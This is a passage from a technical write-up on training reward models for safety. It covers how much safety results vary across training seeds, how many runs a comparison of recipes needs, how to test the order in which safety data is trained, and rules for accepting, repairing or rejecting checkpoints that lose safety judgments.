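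Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues measured this variation in language models (*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, 2025). They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on two harmless instruction datasets, five times each with different seeds, and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. Including a set of runs on answers Llama had written itself, they had 150 checkpoints. An automatic judge counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each checkpoint fulfilled.

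In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests with one training seed and 82% with another, though everything else about the training was the same. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose its words more randomly, made the Llama models more harmful on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral ones, and a researcher who had trained only one Llama model could have concluded the opposite. Some of the 9-point difference between seeds may come from this randomness in writing answers, which a scalar reward model doesn't have.

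The range still gives a rough idea of how many runs a comparison needs. For five draws from a normal distribution, the expected range is 2.33 standard deviations, so a range of 9 points corresponds to a standard deviation σ of about 3.9. A two-sided 5% test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two recipes if each recipe has about 15.7σ²/d² runs, plus one because σ has to be estimated from the runs.

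| True difference between recipes | Runs per recipe, σ = 3.9 points | Runs per recipe, σ = 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 4 | 3 |
| 5 points | 11 | 4 |
| 2 points | 61 | 17 |

The middle column is pessimistic because it uses the worst case that Fraser and colleagues found. Even so, many of the differences between training orders in the published experiments are 2 or 3 points, and some of those experiments used one seed.

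Running two seeds is only slightly better than running one. In *CRAX* (2026), a set of reinforcement learning benchmarks, the average 95% confidence interval was about 90% wide with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, and further seeds helped less. Adding test pairs does not make up for having too few runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reran one language model recipe with only the seed changed and found that the variation between runs was roughly twice the usual error bar, which covers only the choice of test questions.

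*Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models with almost the same accuracy on familiar data and found that they disagreed on unfamiliar answers, especially if their starting models had different pretraining seeds. The developer should therefore measure the variation between runs on answers from the current policy too.

### An experiment on training order

To compare safety-first, safety-last and mixed training in a scalar reward model, a developer could take 10,000 safety pairs and 40,000 pairs on coding and general knowledge. With one starting checkpoint and 50 pairs per step, the three versions would be:

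- Safety first: 200 steps on safety pairs, then 800 on the others.
- Safety last: 800 steps on the other pairs, then 200 on safety.
- Mixed: 1,000 steps, with 10 safety pairs in every batch.

Every version trains once on every pair, for the same number of steps at the same learning rate. Each version needs at least five seeds, and every seed has to go through all the stages, because if all the runs shared one first stage, an unlucky first stage would affect every result. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) is a good model for this. It reran every stage of five training paths for each of three seeds and started each later stage from the same seed's earlier checkpoint.

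Recency is the main confound. The safety-last version has just finished training on safety, so it may do best on the safety pairs even if the order has no lasting effect. To check, the developer can save the three final checkpoints and then train each on the same short stage of mixed data. If the safety-last version keeps its lead, the order had a more durable effect. If it loses the lead, the only practical lesson is that training should end with some safety pairs.

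Learning-rate decay can distort the comparison even more. Under a single cosine schedule that ends at zero, the last 200 steps would get only 1.3% of the total learning rate, so the safety-last version would barely train on safety. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a related effect in pretraining, where adding more high-quality data in the last tenth of the run gave the best result under a schedule that keeps the rate constant until a final decay, but slightly lowered the score under a cosine schedule.

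*Octen-WebGR* (2026), which trains a language model to retrieve web pages, found that the model retained items best when they came late in training but before the learning rate fell too low to learn them. Forgetting depended on the total learning rate over the steps that followed an item, and little on the number of steps. Items followed by 5,900 steps at a very low rate were retained as well as later ones. Important data may therefore be best placed somewhat before the end of training, as *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) also suggests.

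A constant learning rate after a brief warm-up avoids this problem, so the main comparison should use one. But most real pipelines use decay, and the result may depend on the schedule. *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability* (2026) cites a pretraining study in which a curriculum beat random order by more at a constant rate than under standard decay. Repeating the whole experiment with the developer's usual schedule would bring the total to 30 runs.

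The optimiser is a less obvious confound. It stores running averages of past gradients, which carry over from one stage to the next unless the developer resets them. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out that experiments on data order rarely separate the effect of order from the effect of these averages. Developers can test whether the averages matter by resetting them at every stage boundary, and at step 200 or 800 in matching copies of the mixed version. A learning rate may also suit one order better than another, so a pilot should try two or three rates.

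The developer treats each run as one observation, computes its accuracy on needed refusals, needless refusals and the other pairs, then compares the versions' averages across seeds. Applying McNemar's test to the combined flips from all runs would treat 1,000 pairs scored five times as 5,000 independent pairs. If the standard deviation between seeds is 2 points, five seeds per version give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 4 points. The experiment could detect an effect as large as those in the Llama 2 question-answering study, but could easily miss one as small as those in the sequential DPO runs.

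### Accepting, repairing or rejecting a checkpoint

Teams should set the rules for accepting a checkpoint before they see its scores, because a loss is easy to explain away when the model has improved at everything else. Requiring only that no category show a statistically significant decline is a poor rule, because a category with ten pairs would almost always pass.

For the critical categories, a better rule limits how large the loss rate could plausibly be. If none of 59 previously correct judgments are lost, the developer can be 95% confident that the true loss rate is below 5%. The developer needs 93 judgments for the same confidence if one is lost, and 124 if two are lost. Less critical categories can have a looser limit on the net change, but needless refusals also need a limit.

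The coding checkpoint in the example fails badly on toxic substances, where it lost 22 of 45 correct judgments. It also fails on other dangerous requests if that category is critical. It lost 9 of 230 there, or 3.9%, but the true loss rate could be almost 7%.

| What the comparison finds | Decision |
|---|---|
| Every category is within its limit, on the fixed pairs and on new ones | Accept |
| Every category is within its limit, but rescaled safety margins have shrunk | Accept, and replay safety pairs in the next stage |
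| A few categories exceed their limits, and an earlier checkpoint ranked those pairs correctly | Repair, then score every pair again |
| Many categories exceed their limits, or a repair damages others | Reject |

The obvious way to repair the coding checkpoint is to add a short final stage of training on safety pairs. The developer could instead average its weights with those of the previous checkpoint, which requires no training. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that this reduced negative flips in text classifiers by up to a factor of three while keeping the new model's accuracy. The method is untested on reward models, but the developer could try several mixtures and score the test pairs with each.

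The developer can also keep the old checkpoint for prompts that the new one handles badly. Sheng and Lu similarly sent the riskiest 10% of requests to the old language model. This repaired some negative flips but also lost some of the new model's correct answers, and only one of the three cases they highlight showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. Routing could be more precise for a reward model, because its test results already identify the weak category. However, the same checkpoint must score all the answers to a given prompt, because the two checkpoints' scores are on different scales.

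The final decision on whether to accept the repaired model should use the held-back test pairs and a new batch of the policy's answers. *RADE* similarly recommends testing each update on both a permanent set and a fresh one. If the repaired model still fails, the developer goes back to the last accepted checkpoint and changes the stage that caused the regression, by adding replay or lowering its learning rate.
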